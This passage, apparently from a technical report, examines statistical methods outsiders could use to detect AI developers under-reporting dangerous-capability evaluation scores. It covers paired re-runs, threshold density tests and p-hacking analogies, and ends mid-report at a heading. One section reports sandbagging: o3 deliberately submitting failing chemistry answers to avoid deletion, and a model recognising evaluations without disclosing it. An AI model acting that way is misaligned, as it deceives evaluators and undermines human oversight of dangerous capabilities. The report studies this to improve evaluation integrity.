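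This requires four times as many scores in total (original calculation). Subtracting one average from another doubles the variance, so she needs twice as many hacking scores and an equal number of coding scores. The assumption of an equal shortfall may also easily be wrong. A filter that blocks hacking requests but not ordinary coding lowers only her hacking scores and could conceal the bias. The 4-point drop could also come from a developer that inflates its coding scores by 4 points and reports its hacking scores honestly.

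### Predicting the score from general capability

Suppose nobody outside the company can re-run the test. The outsider could predict the score from the model's general ability and ask whether the published number is suspiciously low. With G as a measure of general capability,

p = α + β × G + v + b + e

where α and β describe the usual relationship across many models, and v is how much better or worse this model is in the field than its general ability would suggest. The residual, meaning the published score minus the prediction α + β × G, estimates v + b. She has exchanged one unknown, her own shortfall, for another.

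G could be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI fits to scores on 59 benchmarks and reports for 264 models, but the index would need some adjustment. It takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, so a developer that publishes honest averages could look as if it were under-reporting. It also includes developers' own scores on Cybench, the hacking test. Under-reporting on Cybench would slightly lower the prediction as well as the score, so the outsider should refit the index without Cybench.

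Even with a good index, v can be substantial because models have different strengths. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Jin and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.56 between models' knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, their resistance to harmful requests, and the severity of what they produced when they complied. If the relationship is roughly linear, a predictor with a correlation of 0.56 reduces the standard deviation of what it predicts by only 17% (original calculation). A test of general science would presumably predict dangerous knowledge better than resistance to requests does, but there is little reason to expect small residuals.

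The method fails badly when a developer removes hazardous material from its training data. Suppose general ability predicts 60% on a virology test and the developer publishes 45%. If the developer filtered out most of the relevant virology, the model may be that weak, and the 15-point gap would reflect a successful safety measure rather than under-reporting. An outsider could check this by re-running the test, since a filtered model would score about 45% for them too. An outsider who can't re-run it can check whether the model is also weak on related biology tests that other people have run. Weakness there would support the filtering explanation, but it wouldn't rule out under-reporting, because a developer could do both.

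The residuals also can't reveal a bias that all developers share. If every developer takes 5 points off its virology scores, α is 5 points lower and the residuals don't change. The test can only identify developers that report lower scores than their competitors.

### Comparing a model with its predecessors

The outsider could instead compare a model with the same developer's earlier ones. The change in score from one release to the next is

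p₂ − p₁ = (h₂ − h₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + random error

A constant bias cancels out when a developer's scores are compared with its own earlier ones, so a company that has always reported 5 points too low will pass. But if a developer starts underreporting its scores only when a model gets close to a threshold, they would dip relative to its earlier progress.

For automated AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI progress, establishing the baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. The aim is to find models that progress unusually fast, but an outsider could use the same steps to look for unusually low scores. This assumes that real capability would have continued on its trend.

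Developers' product decisions can break the trend. The released o3, for example, scored 35 points below its December predecessor on ARC Prize's low settings. A cheaper model, a new data filter or a different counting rule could also break it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a fixed computing budget can miss improvements in newer models, which make better use of extra computing. Progress would then seem to slow even though the test had not changed. The paper recommends reporting scores over a range of budgets and using the same range when comparing generations of models.

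Some measures show little trend over time. Over 41 months of releases, Jin and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge rose in every model family they tested, but the severity of harmful answers stayed within an 8.6-point range. A dip in a knowledge score is therefore more informative than a flat severity score.

Bias is even harder to detect when there are few earlier releases. If the scores of four earlier releases follow a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 5 points, a forecast of the fifth score has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The fifth score would have to be biased by about 22 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, even if the outsider knew the noise level in advance (original calculation, assuming evenly spaced releases).

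### Several outside testers

Adding more outside testers does not solve the problem, because each one adds an unknown shortfall along with an average score. There is always one more unknown than there are averages. With three outside testers and the developer, for example, there are four average scores but five unknowns: the average honest score, the developer's bias and the three testers' shortfalls.

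Extra testers show how much set-ups matter. If three of them get 40%, 43% and 47% with the same model, it isn't credible that differences in set-up change the score by at most 2 points. The highest score is probably the closest to what the model can do, because a poor set-up is much more likely to lower a score than to raise it. But if all the testers lack the same tool, their scores will be close together and too low.

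Medical researchers have a related problem when they evaluate a new test for a disease without a perfectly reliable test, or gold standard, to compare it with. One solution is a latent class model, which treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates it together with the accuracy of the tests. Two tests on one group of patients aren't enough. They produce four combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each test detects it, and how often each test correctly clears a healthy patient. With three tests, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, and the model can be solved.

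The medical method depends on patients being either sick or healthy. An average score has no such division, but a single task nearly does, because the model either can solve it or can't. A model that solves a hard hacking task has shown that it can, so false positives should be rare. That removes two of the five unknowns, so two testers are enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's run solved 12 of 40 tasks, the outsider's run solved 15, and 10 tasks were solved in both. The developer's run solved 10 of the outsider's 15, which suggests that it solves about two-thirds of the tasks the model can solve. If so, the model can solve about 12 / (2/3) = 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%, although the developer published 30%. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

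The method assumes that, among the solvable tasks, one tester's successes are independent of the other's. They won't be, because some tasks are easier and both testers will solve those. This inflates the overlap, so the estimate of 18 is too low. A medical latent class model goes wrong in the same way if both tests miss early infections. The outsider also needs to know which tasks the developer's run solved, and reports often give only a total. Successes can also be false, for instance when a model with web access finds the answer online. In its browsing tests, OpenAI blocked some websites and used a second model to look for this kind of cheating.

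The 45% estimate is for the largest share of tasks the model could solve. The developer may have claimed only to report the share the model solves with one attempt per task, in which case the developer could have reported 30% honestly.

### Errors that every tester shares

Suppose something changes everyone's score by the same amount, w. The two equations become

p = h + w + b + e

r = h + w + g + u

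and w cancels when the outsider subtracts. It would cancel with fifty testers too.

Jin and colleagues found an error of this kind by comparing an AI judge's scores with those of human experts, rather than with scores from similar testers. The judge graded dangerous answers, and three experts, who agreed well with each other, graded a sample of them. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did, but on a 100-point scale it scored them 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to rank models. If a developer and an outsider had both relied on this judge, their scores could have matched and both been about 20 points too high.

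Faulty questions have the same effect. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems when it revised the benchmark in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Until then, the same errors affected the scores of everyone who used those problems, so comparing OpenAI's results with Epoch AI's could not have exposed them.

In both examples, a developer that runs the flawed test properly and publishes the result has reported honestly, so neither is under-reporting. But the result would still mislead a reader who wants to know how dangerous the model is.

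The most worrying shared error comes from the model itself. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and how some then perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

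If a model that could score 60% holds back 15 points whenever it suspects a test, the developer and outside evaluators will both measure 45%, and the paired difference will be zero however many pairs there are. Asking the model isn't a reliable check either. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

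If the model recognizes one party's tests more easily than the other's, the error becomes visible but looks like biased reporting. Suppose the same model recognizes 80% of the developer's tasks and 40% of the outsider's, and so loses 12 points on the developer's test and 6 on the outsider's. The developer then appears to under-report by 6 points, even though it published exactly what it measured (original calculation from invented inputs).

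Detecting sandbagging takes evidence other than scores. O'Brien notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. He recommends that companies keep that reasoning readable and give independent evaluators access to models' internal workings, but warns that competition may push developers towards models that reason in a form people can't read.

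## Sample sizes for tests that look only at the pattern of published scores

Under-reporting can make published scores pile up just below a threshold, and an outsider can check for this pattern without re-running any evaluations. Because the check needs no second measurement, any shortfall in the outsider's own scores doesn't matter. The number of published scores needed depends mostly on how the developers under-report. In the best case, six scores close to the threshold can be enough, but some forms of under-reporting leave no pattern.

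### Counting scores on each side of a threshold

Economists developed tests like this to check whether people cheat at eligibility cut-offs. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2022) describes how researchers estimate a programme's effect by comparing those who barely qualified with those who barely missed out. In 1965, for example, US counties received help applying for funds from Head Start, a social programme, if their poverty rate was above that of the 300th poorest county. The comparison fails if counties can manipulate their own figures to qualify, so researchers check whether suspiciously many are on the favourable side of the cut-off. For an AI developer, the favourable side of a capability threshold is below it.

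Bugni and Canay (2020), in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics*, propose a simple version of the check. Applied to evaluation scores, it works like this:

1. The outsider takes the q scores closest to the threshold, whichever side they are on.
2. She counts how many are at or above it.
3. If developers report honestly, each of these scores is about equally likely to be on either side, so the count should behave like the number of heads in q coin tosses.
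4. She calculates how often q tosses would give a split at least as uneven as hers, and declares a pattern if the answer is below 5%.

Detecting bias this way takes at least six scores. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so even five scores that all point the same way would not be significant at the 5% level.

For 80% power, the number of scores needed near the threshold is

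n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w × (1 − w))) / (w − 0.5))²

where w is the true share below the threshold. This is the 2.8 rule adapted to counts, with 0.5 as the standard deviation of a single coin toss. For a 60/40 split, it gives ((0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1)², or about 194.

The split can be used to estimate how often developers lowered scores that were just above the threshold. Suppose honest reporting would put 50 scores just above the threshold and 50 just below. A split of 60 below and 40 above then means that developers moved 10 of the upper 50, or 20%, below the threshold. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten published scores falls close to the threshold (original calculations).

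| Split, below/above | Share of scores just above the threshold that developers lowered | Scores needed near the threshold | Published scores needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 20% | 194 | 1,940 |
| 70/30 | 40% | 47 | 470 |
| 80/20 | 60% | 20 | 200 |

A one-sided test, which looks only for an excess below the threshold, reduces the numbers near the threshold to 153, 37 and 15.

Counting scores near the threshold works better than a paired test when developers care only about thresholds. If they lowered every score that landed just above the threshold, six scores near it would be enough to detect the bias, which would take about 60 scores in total. Only one score in twenty would be too low, so lowering those scores by 5 points would reduce the average by just 0.25 points. A paired test would need about 3,300 pairs to detect that at the 5-point noise level (original calculation).

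The outsider has to choose how far from the threshold to look. If she doubled the width of her window in the example, she would have 100 honest scores on each side, and moving the same 10 across the threshold would produce a split of only 55/45. She would then need 783 scores in the window instead of 194.

The more serious problem is the assumption of an even split. On a hard benchmark, unbiased scores probably become rarer towards the top of the scale, so more of them fall below the threshold than above it. If the split without bias is 55/45, a statistical test on 194 scores will raise a false alarm 28% of the time, and one on 1,000 scores will do so 89% of the time (original calculations).

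The error can also go the other way because scores come in steps. Anthropic set a threshold of 50% for one set of 42 software tasks. A model that attempts each task once can get only two scores in the 5 points below the threshold (45.2% and 47.6%) but three in the 5 points from the threshold upwards (50.0%, 52.4% and 54.8%). If all five are equally likely, honest reporting puts 40% of these scores below the threshold and 60% at or above it. Developers could then move one in six of the upper scores below the threshold and produce an even split.

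### Testing for a jump in the density

The number of scores can slope gradually without any bias, but a sudden drop exactly at the threshold is suspicious. Density-discontinuity tests look for such a drop by estimating the density of scores immediately below and immediately above the threshold and checking whether the two differ.

Most versions fit a smooth curve to the data on each side. Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, uses the distances between scores instead:

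1. The outsider picks a number q and finds the q-th closest score on each side of the threshold.
2. She measures how far each of these two scores is from the threshold.
3. She divides the distance below by the sum of the two distances.
4. She compares the result with the range that chance would produce around one half.

Suppose the threshold is 50%, the tenth-closest score below it is 48%, and the tenth-closest above it is 54%. The result is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33, because the scores are twice as dense below the threshold. With ten scores on each side, chance alone produces a result between 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of cases, so 0.33 is not significant. With 30 on each side, the range narrows to 0.375 to 0.625, and 0.33 would be significant (original calculations).

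The method needs only slightly fewer scores than counting. To detect density ratios of 60/40, 70/30 and 80/20, it needs about 192, 46 and 18 scores near the threshold, while counting needs 194, 47 and 20 (original calculations). Firmin compared the two tests on 2 to 100 nearby scores, with the density twice as high on one side of the threshold, and found that his test had 5.6 percentage points more power on average. Much of this advantage arises because a count has to be a whole number. With 21 scores, a counting test can have a false positive rate of 2.6% or 7.8%, but nothing in between. The two tests perform almost identically when there are many scores.

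In Firmin's simulations, such tests rarely detected mild manipulation. He drew 500 values from a bell curve centred on the threshold and moved some of those just above it to the other side. This created a 60/40 imbalance at the threshold, but the imbalance disappeared within a tenth of a standard deviation, so he moved only about two of the 500 values (original calculation). His test detected the manipulation 9.5% of the time, and 15.5% of the time with 1,000 values. A widely used test based on smooth curves detected it 4.6% and 5.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

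The test used only 44 of the 500 values and 62 of the 1,000. The first share is close to the one in ten assumed above, but the share falls as the sample grows because Firmin's rule increases q, the number of values used, only with the square root of the sample size. The rule is meant to keep the slope of the curve from distorting the result. Under that rule, getting 194 values near the threshold would take roughly 10,000 in total, about five times the 1,940 in the table (original calculation).

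The test is also easier to apply when the threshold is in the middle of the scores. When the threshold was two standard deviations above the average, Firmin's rule selected only 4 of 500 values. Using the nearest 20 values anyway made the test reject honest data 49.8% of the time, because the curve is so steep there. A capability threshold may well be this far above the average if most models score far below it.

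### What simulations of selective reporting found

The most detailed power figures for tests of this kind come from economics, where researchers have an incentive to get a p-value below 5%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting a favourable one.

To detect p-hacking, an analyst has to know what p-values look like without it. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) proves that for most common statistical tests, p-values from many studies without p-hacking have a smooth distribution that never rises as p increases. For t-tests, the most common kind, the distribution also has to stay below a known ceiling.

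Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, then simulated researchers who break these rules. Each researcher had 200 observations, looked for an effect that didn't exist, and could choose which of three control variables (other factors that might influence the outcome) to include. Half of the researchers reported their first result. In one version of the simulation, the other half tried different sets of controls until the p-value fell to 5% or less, and reported the smallest one if it never did. In the other version, they ran every combination and reported the smallest p-value. The table shows how often four tests detected p-hacking.

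| Test | What it looks for | Power when researchers stop at 5% | Power when they always report the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | More p-values just under 5% than slightly further below | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Discontinuity | A jump at 5% | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Upper bounds | Distribution above the ceiling, or changing too steeply | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Combined | Wrong slope or curvature, or a breach of the bounds | 70.2% | 4.5% |

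Each simulation drew 5,000 p-values, but the tests used only those of 0.15 or less. About 750 would fall in that range if nobody searched, and somewhat more would if half of the researchers searched (original calculation). Even so, only the combined test had reasonable power, and none of the tests could detect researchers who always reported the smallest value.

The binomial test in the table compares two narrow groups that are both below the 5% line, while the counting test described earlier counts results on either side of it. Elliott and colleagues left out the counting test because a cluster of real effects of similar size can create an excess on one side without any p-hacking. AI scores could have the same problem if several models of one generation have similar abilities.

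The tests' power varied with the kind of search. When researchers chose among instruments (variables that economists use to isolate a cause), the combined test had 95% power against those who stopped once the p-value fell below 5%, and 14% against those who always reported the smallest p-value. When researchers searched among methods of calculating the standard error, the binomial test was as good as any other, with 22% power. Changing the method moves a p-value only slightly, so successful searches end just under 5% and create a hump there. A developer that lowers its scores only enough to get under a threshold would create a similar hump, which makes the bias easier to detect by counting the scores just below the threshold.

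### Why the form of selection matters more than the count

A smaller example shows why one kind of search is harder to detect. Suppose two researchers each have two independent data sets with no real effect in either. The first researcher reports the p-value from the first data set if it is 5% or less, and otherwise the smaller of the two p-values. The second always reports the smaller one. Both get a significant result 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time instead of 5%, so they mislead readers equally often.

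But the two researchers' p-values have different distributions. If the density under honest reporting is 1, the formulas in the 2024 paper give the first researcher a density of 1.95 just below the 5% line and 1.90 just above it. The second researcher's density passes through 1.90 at the line without a jump. The outsider would need about 46,500 p-values near the line to detect the first researcher's jump by counting (original calculation), but no number of p-values would make this test work on the second researcher.

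Two of the four forms of under-reporting resemble what the second researcher did. If weak elicitation takes 5 points off every score, the whole distribution moves down but stays just as smooth. The same is true if developers publish the lowest of several runs. Neither practice creates a jump at a threshold, however many scores are published.

Leaving results out can be much easier to detect. Elliott and colleagues also simulated journals that were ten times as likely to publish a result if its p-value was 5% or less. The power of the discontinuity test rose from 26.3% to 99.7% when researchers stopped at 5%, and from 4.8% to 95.3% when they always reported the smallest value. When the chance of publication fell gradually as the p-value rose, its power was only 16.5% and 4.5%, respectively. By analogy, a developer would leave a clear jump in its published scores if it dropped every evaluation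 that reached the threshold, but not if it only became gradually more likely to drop an evaluation as the score rose.

The upper-bounds test also had almost 100% power against gradual selection. The test won't help with AI scores, because its upper bound comes from the mathematics of p-values, and nothing comparable limits how many models can score 30% on a hacking test when developers report results without bias.

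### Selective reporting that leaves no trace

A better test would not solve the whole problem. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that some selective reporting is invisible to every test based on the distribution of results. He works with t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. An honest one is

T = H + Z

where H is the true effect and Z is luck, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A histogram of honest results is therefore some distribution of true effects, blurred by luck. An analyst can detect selective reporting only if no distribution of true effects could have produced the histogram.

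Suppose the true effects also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each researcher obtains two t-statistics for the same effect and reports the larger. The reported value is

T = Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃)

where Z₁ is the true effect and the maximum is the luck that the researcher selected. But an honest researcher would get exactly the same distribution if Z₁ were the luck and the maximum were the true effect. The two histograms are identical, so no test can distinguish them.

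Faridani extends this to researchers who report the largest of K results. If the results are independent apart from the shared true effect, the practice is undetectable whenever the true effects contain an independent bell-shaped component with a variance of at least 1 − 1/K, measured in squared standard errors. The same holds for reporting the smallest. If a developer publishes the lowest of ten runs, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points as assumed earlier, the component needs a standard deviation of at least √0.9 × 2, or 1.9 points (original calculation). Models' true scores on a test probably vary by much more than that. If the variation includes an independent bell-shaped component of at least this size, as seems plausible, the practice would be undetectable from the published scores.

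Even severe bias can be undetectable. In one of Faridani's examples, no study has a real effect, but researchers report standard errors half as large as the true ones. They find significant results 33% of the time instead of 5%, and the histogram looks like one that honest researchers would produce if many effects were real.

Any form of selective reporting is hard to detect when it is rare. Faridani shows that if true effects vary over a continuous range and the share of selective reporters is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test detects selective reporting more often than it gives a false positive. The value of 1/√n is 5% for 400 results and 1% for 10,000, although the formula gives only the rough scale of the limit.

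His own test, the projection test, is more general than the earlier ones. It finds the histogram closest to the observed one that honest reporting could produce, measures the distance between them, and uses resampled data to estimate how large a distance chance would produce. With enough data, it will detect any selective reporting that is detectable. It is also less sensitive to rounding, which creates false bumps in the data. In a simulation that repeatedly drew 1,500 real medical trials and switched the outcomes of some, it was the only one of eight tests with both meaningful power and an acceptable false positive rate.

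Tests that look only at the pattern of published scores appear to need thousands of results. Faridani found distortions in a set of 19,155 t-statistics from 641 economics articles. The set covered four research methods, and the smallest group had 2,775 t-statistics. He found no significant distortion in 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials.

The projection test also requires an estimate of how much each result could vary by chance. An outsider could adapt the test by dividing each AI score's distance from its threshold by the score's standard error, but only if the report includes a credible standard error. This would not work for scores close to 0% or 100%, because chance variation there doesn't follow a bell curve.

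### Comparing small evaluations with large ones

Medical researchers often look for selective reporting with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies vary more around the same average than results from large ones, so a complete set of results forms a symmetrical funnel. If disappointing small studies are missing, the funnel is lopsided. Egger's test, the usual statistical version, checks whether results change systematically with their standard errors.

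This test is meant to detect developers publishing only the lowest of several runs, which the threshold tests can't detect. This practice lowers a score by c × σ on average, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and c depends on the number of runs. Smaller evaluations have a larger σ, so their scores fall more. If the outsider plots each score's shortfall from its expected value against σ, the slope should be zero for honestly reported scores and c for scores that are the lowest of several runs.

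An analyst first needs an expected value for each published score, because a hacking test and a virology test measure different things. If she can't re-run the tests, she has to predict the scores from the models' general capability, and errors in those predictions add noise.

The table compares equal numbers of scores from large and small evaluations. It uses the run-to-run standard deviations given earlier, 1.5 points for a 500-task agentic test and 5.3 for a 40-task one, and assumes prediction errors of 5 and 10 points. The sample sizes are this report's own calculations for a two-sided test with 80% power.

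| Published run | Extra points lost on small evaluations | Total scores needed, 5-point prediction error | Total scores needed, 10-point prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 2 | 2.1 | 276 | 788 |
| Lowest of 5 | 4.4 | 66 | 186 |
| Lowest of 10 | 5.8 | 38 | 106 |

These numbers are smaller than most of those for threshold tests, partly because every score contributes, not only those near a threshold. But the result is harder to interpret. The smallest evaluations are often long agentic tasks, where a missing tool lowers scores the most, so weak elicitation could produce the same slope even if no one selected which run to report. General capability may also predict performance on these tasks less well. If it consistently predicts too high a score for them, even an honest developer will appear to under-report. And if weak elicitation lowers scores on large and small evaluations by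 the same number of points, it produces no slope.

### Applying these tests to AI evaluation reports

The threshold tests need a numerical cut-off on the same scale as the scores. Cattaneo and Titiunik also stress that the cut-off has to exist beforehand. If a developer sets its threshold after seeing what its models can do, it can place the threshold just above a cluster of honestly reported scores.

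The main capability thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, a doubling in the pace of progress, but the company has to estimate that pace and can't get it directly from a test score.

Some individual evaluations do have numerical thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 gives at least three, for the 42 software tasks, a set of AI research tasks and the robot-training task. None of the released models' scores quoted earlier from these tests is within 5 points of its threshold (0.05 on the decimal scales), so a test using a 5-point window would include none of them.

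The outsider could combine such evaluations by expressing each score as a distance from its evaluation's threshold, in standard errors. That would give her more scores to count but would not make an even split more likely. If developers usually set thresholds well above what their current models can do, honest scores will fall below the threshold more often than above it on every evaluation.

She could also invent a common threshold, such as the average score of human experts on a virology test. Developers might well prefer to stay below it, but if reaching it doesn't trigger any obligation, she has little reason to expect a jump there.

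The smoothness assumption is doubtful too. A developer may hold back a model that crosses a threshold until its safeguards are ready, so its score appears late or never. Another may remove dangerous material from the training data until the model tests below the threshold. Both practices leave a gap just above the threshold, even if every published score is accurate. The manipulation tests in economics have the same limitation. A jump at the cut-off shows that something sorts results around it, but an outsider needs other evidence to tell whether the developer changed the score, the model or the release date.

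## How many models, scores and releases are available

An outsider may need anywhere from six scores to several thousand to detect a bias, depending on the bias and the test. Public databases hold around 100,000 AI test results, but very few pair a developer's score with an outsider's, and most have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Scores from the same developer also tend to share the same errors, so several hundred of them can provide no more information than a few dozen independent ones.

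### Scores reported by two parties

The project behind *Evaluation Cards* maintains a database of published results. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with contributions from 30 organizations. Its main figures count different things:

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Individual results | 101,955 |
| Pairs of one model and one benchmark | 49,865 |
| Pairs with scores from more than one party | about 900 (1.8%) |
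| Pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider | 180 |
| Metric groups (one model, benchmark and metric) with scores from several organizations | 181 |
| Metric groups in which those scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 |

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, scores come from only one party. Only 180 of the roughly 900 remaining pairs include a score from the developer, so most presumably involve two outsiders. A paired test for developer bias can use only those 180. If they were independent and well matched, the test could detect a bias of about 1 point at the 5-point noise level, or 2 points at the 10-point level (original calculation).

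The database doesn't contain enough information to match them. Repeating an ordinary test requires at least the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. At least one of these is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Tests of agents also require a plan and a set of limits, which are always missing. Among the 180 pairs, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none. An outsider would have to search the developers' own reports for the missing settings, and the reports that Reed and colleagues checked were incomplete.

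Some pairs may compare different models. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, the database lists a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may well have tested different ones. In a manual check, the name-matching software was right for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. If those errors are independent, it gets all three right about two-thirds of the time (original calculation).

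Most of the benchmarks test areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In the safety category, only 0.8% of reporting comes from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. The low safety figure offers little reassurance about tests of dangerous capabilities, because the category mixes tests of toxicity and harm avoidance with a few hacking tests such as Cybench. *Evaluation Cards* doesn't break down the 180 pairs by type of danger. If we assume that one in twenty measured a dangerous capability, the outsider would have nine pairs, and her minimum detectable bias at the 10-point noise level would be about 11 points.

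### What the 5% flag shows

The database flags a gap between two organizations when it exceeds 5% of the metric's scale, which is 5 points for a percentage score. Flagged gaps appear in 94 of the 181 metric groups (52%), and about 65 of the roughly 900 multi-party pairs (7%) have a flagged gap on at least one metric. There are probably far fewer metric groups than pairs because many pairs have no metric that both parties reported, so no gap could appear.

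The choice matters if the outsider wants to estimate noise from these data. If every gap comes from honest reporting and involves two organizations, and the gaps follow a bell curve, a flag rate of 52% implies a standard deviation of 7.8 points for the differences, while 7.2% implies 2.8 points (original calculations). The 7.8-point estimate is better if most of the 900 pairs really can't be compared, and it falls between the 5-point and 10-point noise levels used earlier.

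A flag is weak evidence of bias in any single case, because the rule does not account for sampling error. Given the earlier noise estimate of 10.2 points for a hacking test with 40 shared tasks, two honest testers would trigger the flag 62% of the time.

Developers' reports also contain scores for other companies' models, but many are copied. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developer took some or all of its comparison scores from other reports. A score copied into ten reports is still one measurement, so the outsider should count it once. In eight of the reports, the developer re-ran the other models itself under one set-up. Those are outside scores, although a company has a reason to make its competitors look weak. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

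The database is also incomplete. For instance, it lists only developer-reported results for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI runs that benchmark itself. A more thorough search would probably find more than 180 pairs.

### Releases in the past year

The outsider could instead start from the evaluation reports and arrange new re-runs. The number of launches then limits how much she can collect. This is a minimum count for three developers from December 2025 to November 2026:

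| Developer | Launches | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 / Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | 2 |

The Anthropic row comes mostly from the company's system cards and launch posts, such as *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), and from the list on its *Announcements* page. The OpenAI row is the least certain. It includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, for which OpenAI announced a capability rating, but it may leave out models from early in the period.

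Counting launches takes some judgement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different safeguards, so they count once. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as three models of different sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna) with one system card, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. They are three models but count here as one release, because the same team prepared the report at the same time.

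A launch doesn't guarantee usable scores. Google ran its dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a short summary, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long sections on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. But thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained of often finding scores with no way to tell what they meant, which also prevents outsiders from re-running those tests. Google's previous detailed report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, came out in November 2025, just before the period in the table.

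Nobody seems to have published a count of the scores in each report across all types of danger. Ho and Berg's counts of four and ten biology tests give a rough idea. An Anthropic system card from February 2026 lists at least five kinds of biology test. Reports usually cover hacking and AI research as well, so 15 scores per release is a reasonable assumption for a detailed report and on the high side for a short one. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's report on that model "pretty thin".

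At 15 scores each, the 18 launches in the table would yield 270 scores. The outsider should count each evaluation once, even if the report gives several numbers for it. For example, Opus 4's average and best-of-30 results on the creative biology test are not two independent checks on Anthropic.

### Scores to leave out

Some of these scores are so close to the maximum that they could hardly be understated. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model scored about 100% on Cybench when a success in any of 30 attempts counted. It quotes Anthropic as saying that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". A published score of 100% is good evidence that the developer didn't understate that result, but it isn't evidence about the developer's other scores.

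The outsider should use other models' scores or her own re-run to decide whether a test is saturated and should be dropped. If she dropped every published score above 95%, she would remove an honest report of 98% but keep a score that a developer had lowered from 98% to 90%, so the remaining sample would look more biased than the full one.

A developer also has little reason to lower a score after declaring that the model has reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2), so only the tests that bear on CB-2 could still trigger new obligations. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for hacking but below Critical. OpenAI could therefore gain from low scores on tests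 of Critical abilities, but scores that only confirmed the High rating no longer mattered much. The outsider can still use scores the developer had little reason to lower as a comparison group to estimate how far her own set-up falls short.

Many launches are also of models weaker than one the developer has already assessed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, and said that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Sonnet 5 was much worse at hacking than the Opus models available at the time. If Anthropic understates the strongest model's scores, weaker models can pass by comparison even if their own scores are accurate, so testing the weaker models may reveal no bias.

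Individual scores may also matter less than they used to. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complained that models had saturated Anthropic's formal tests and that the company was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". A developer that relies on judgement can reach a convenient conclusion without publishing any low scores, and no test of the scores would detect that.

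### Why 720 scores can be worth 26

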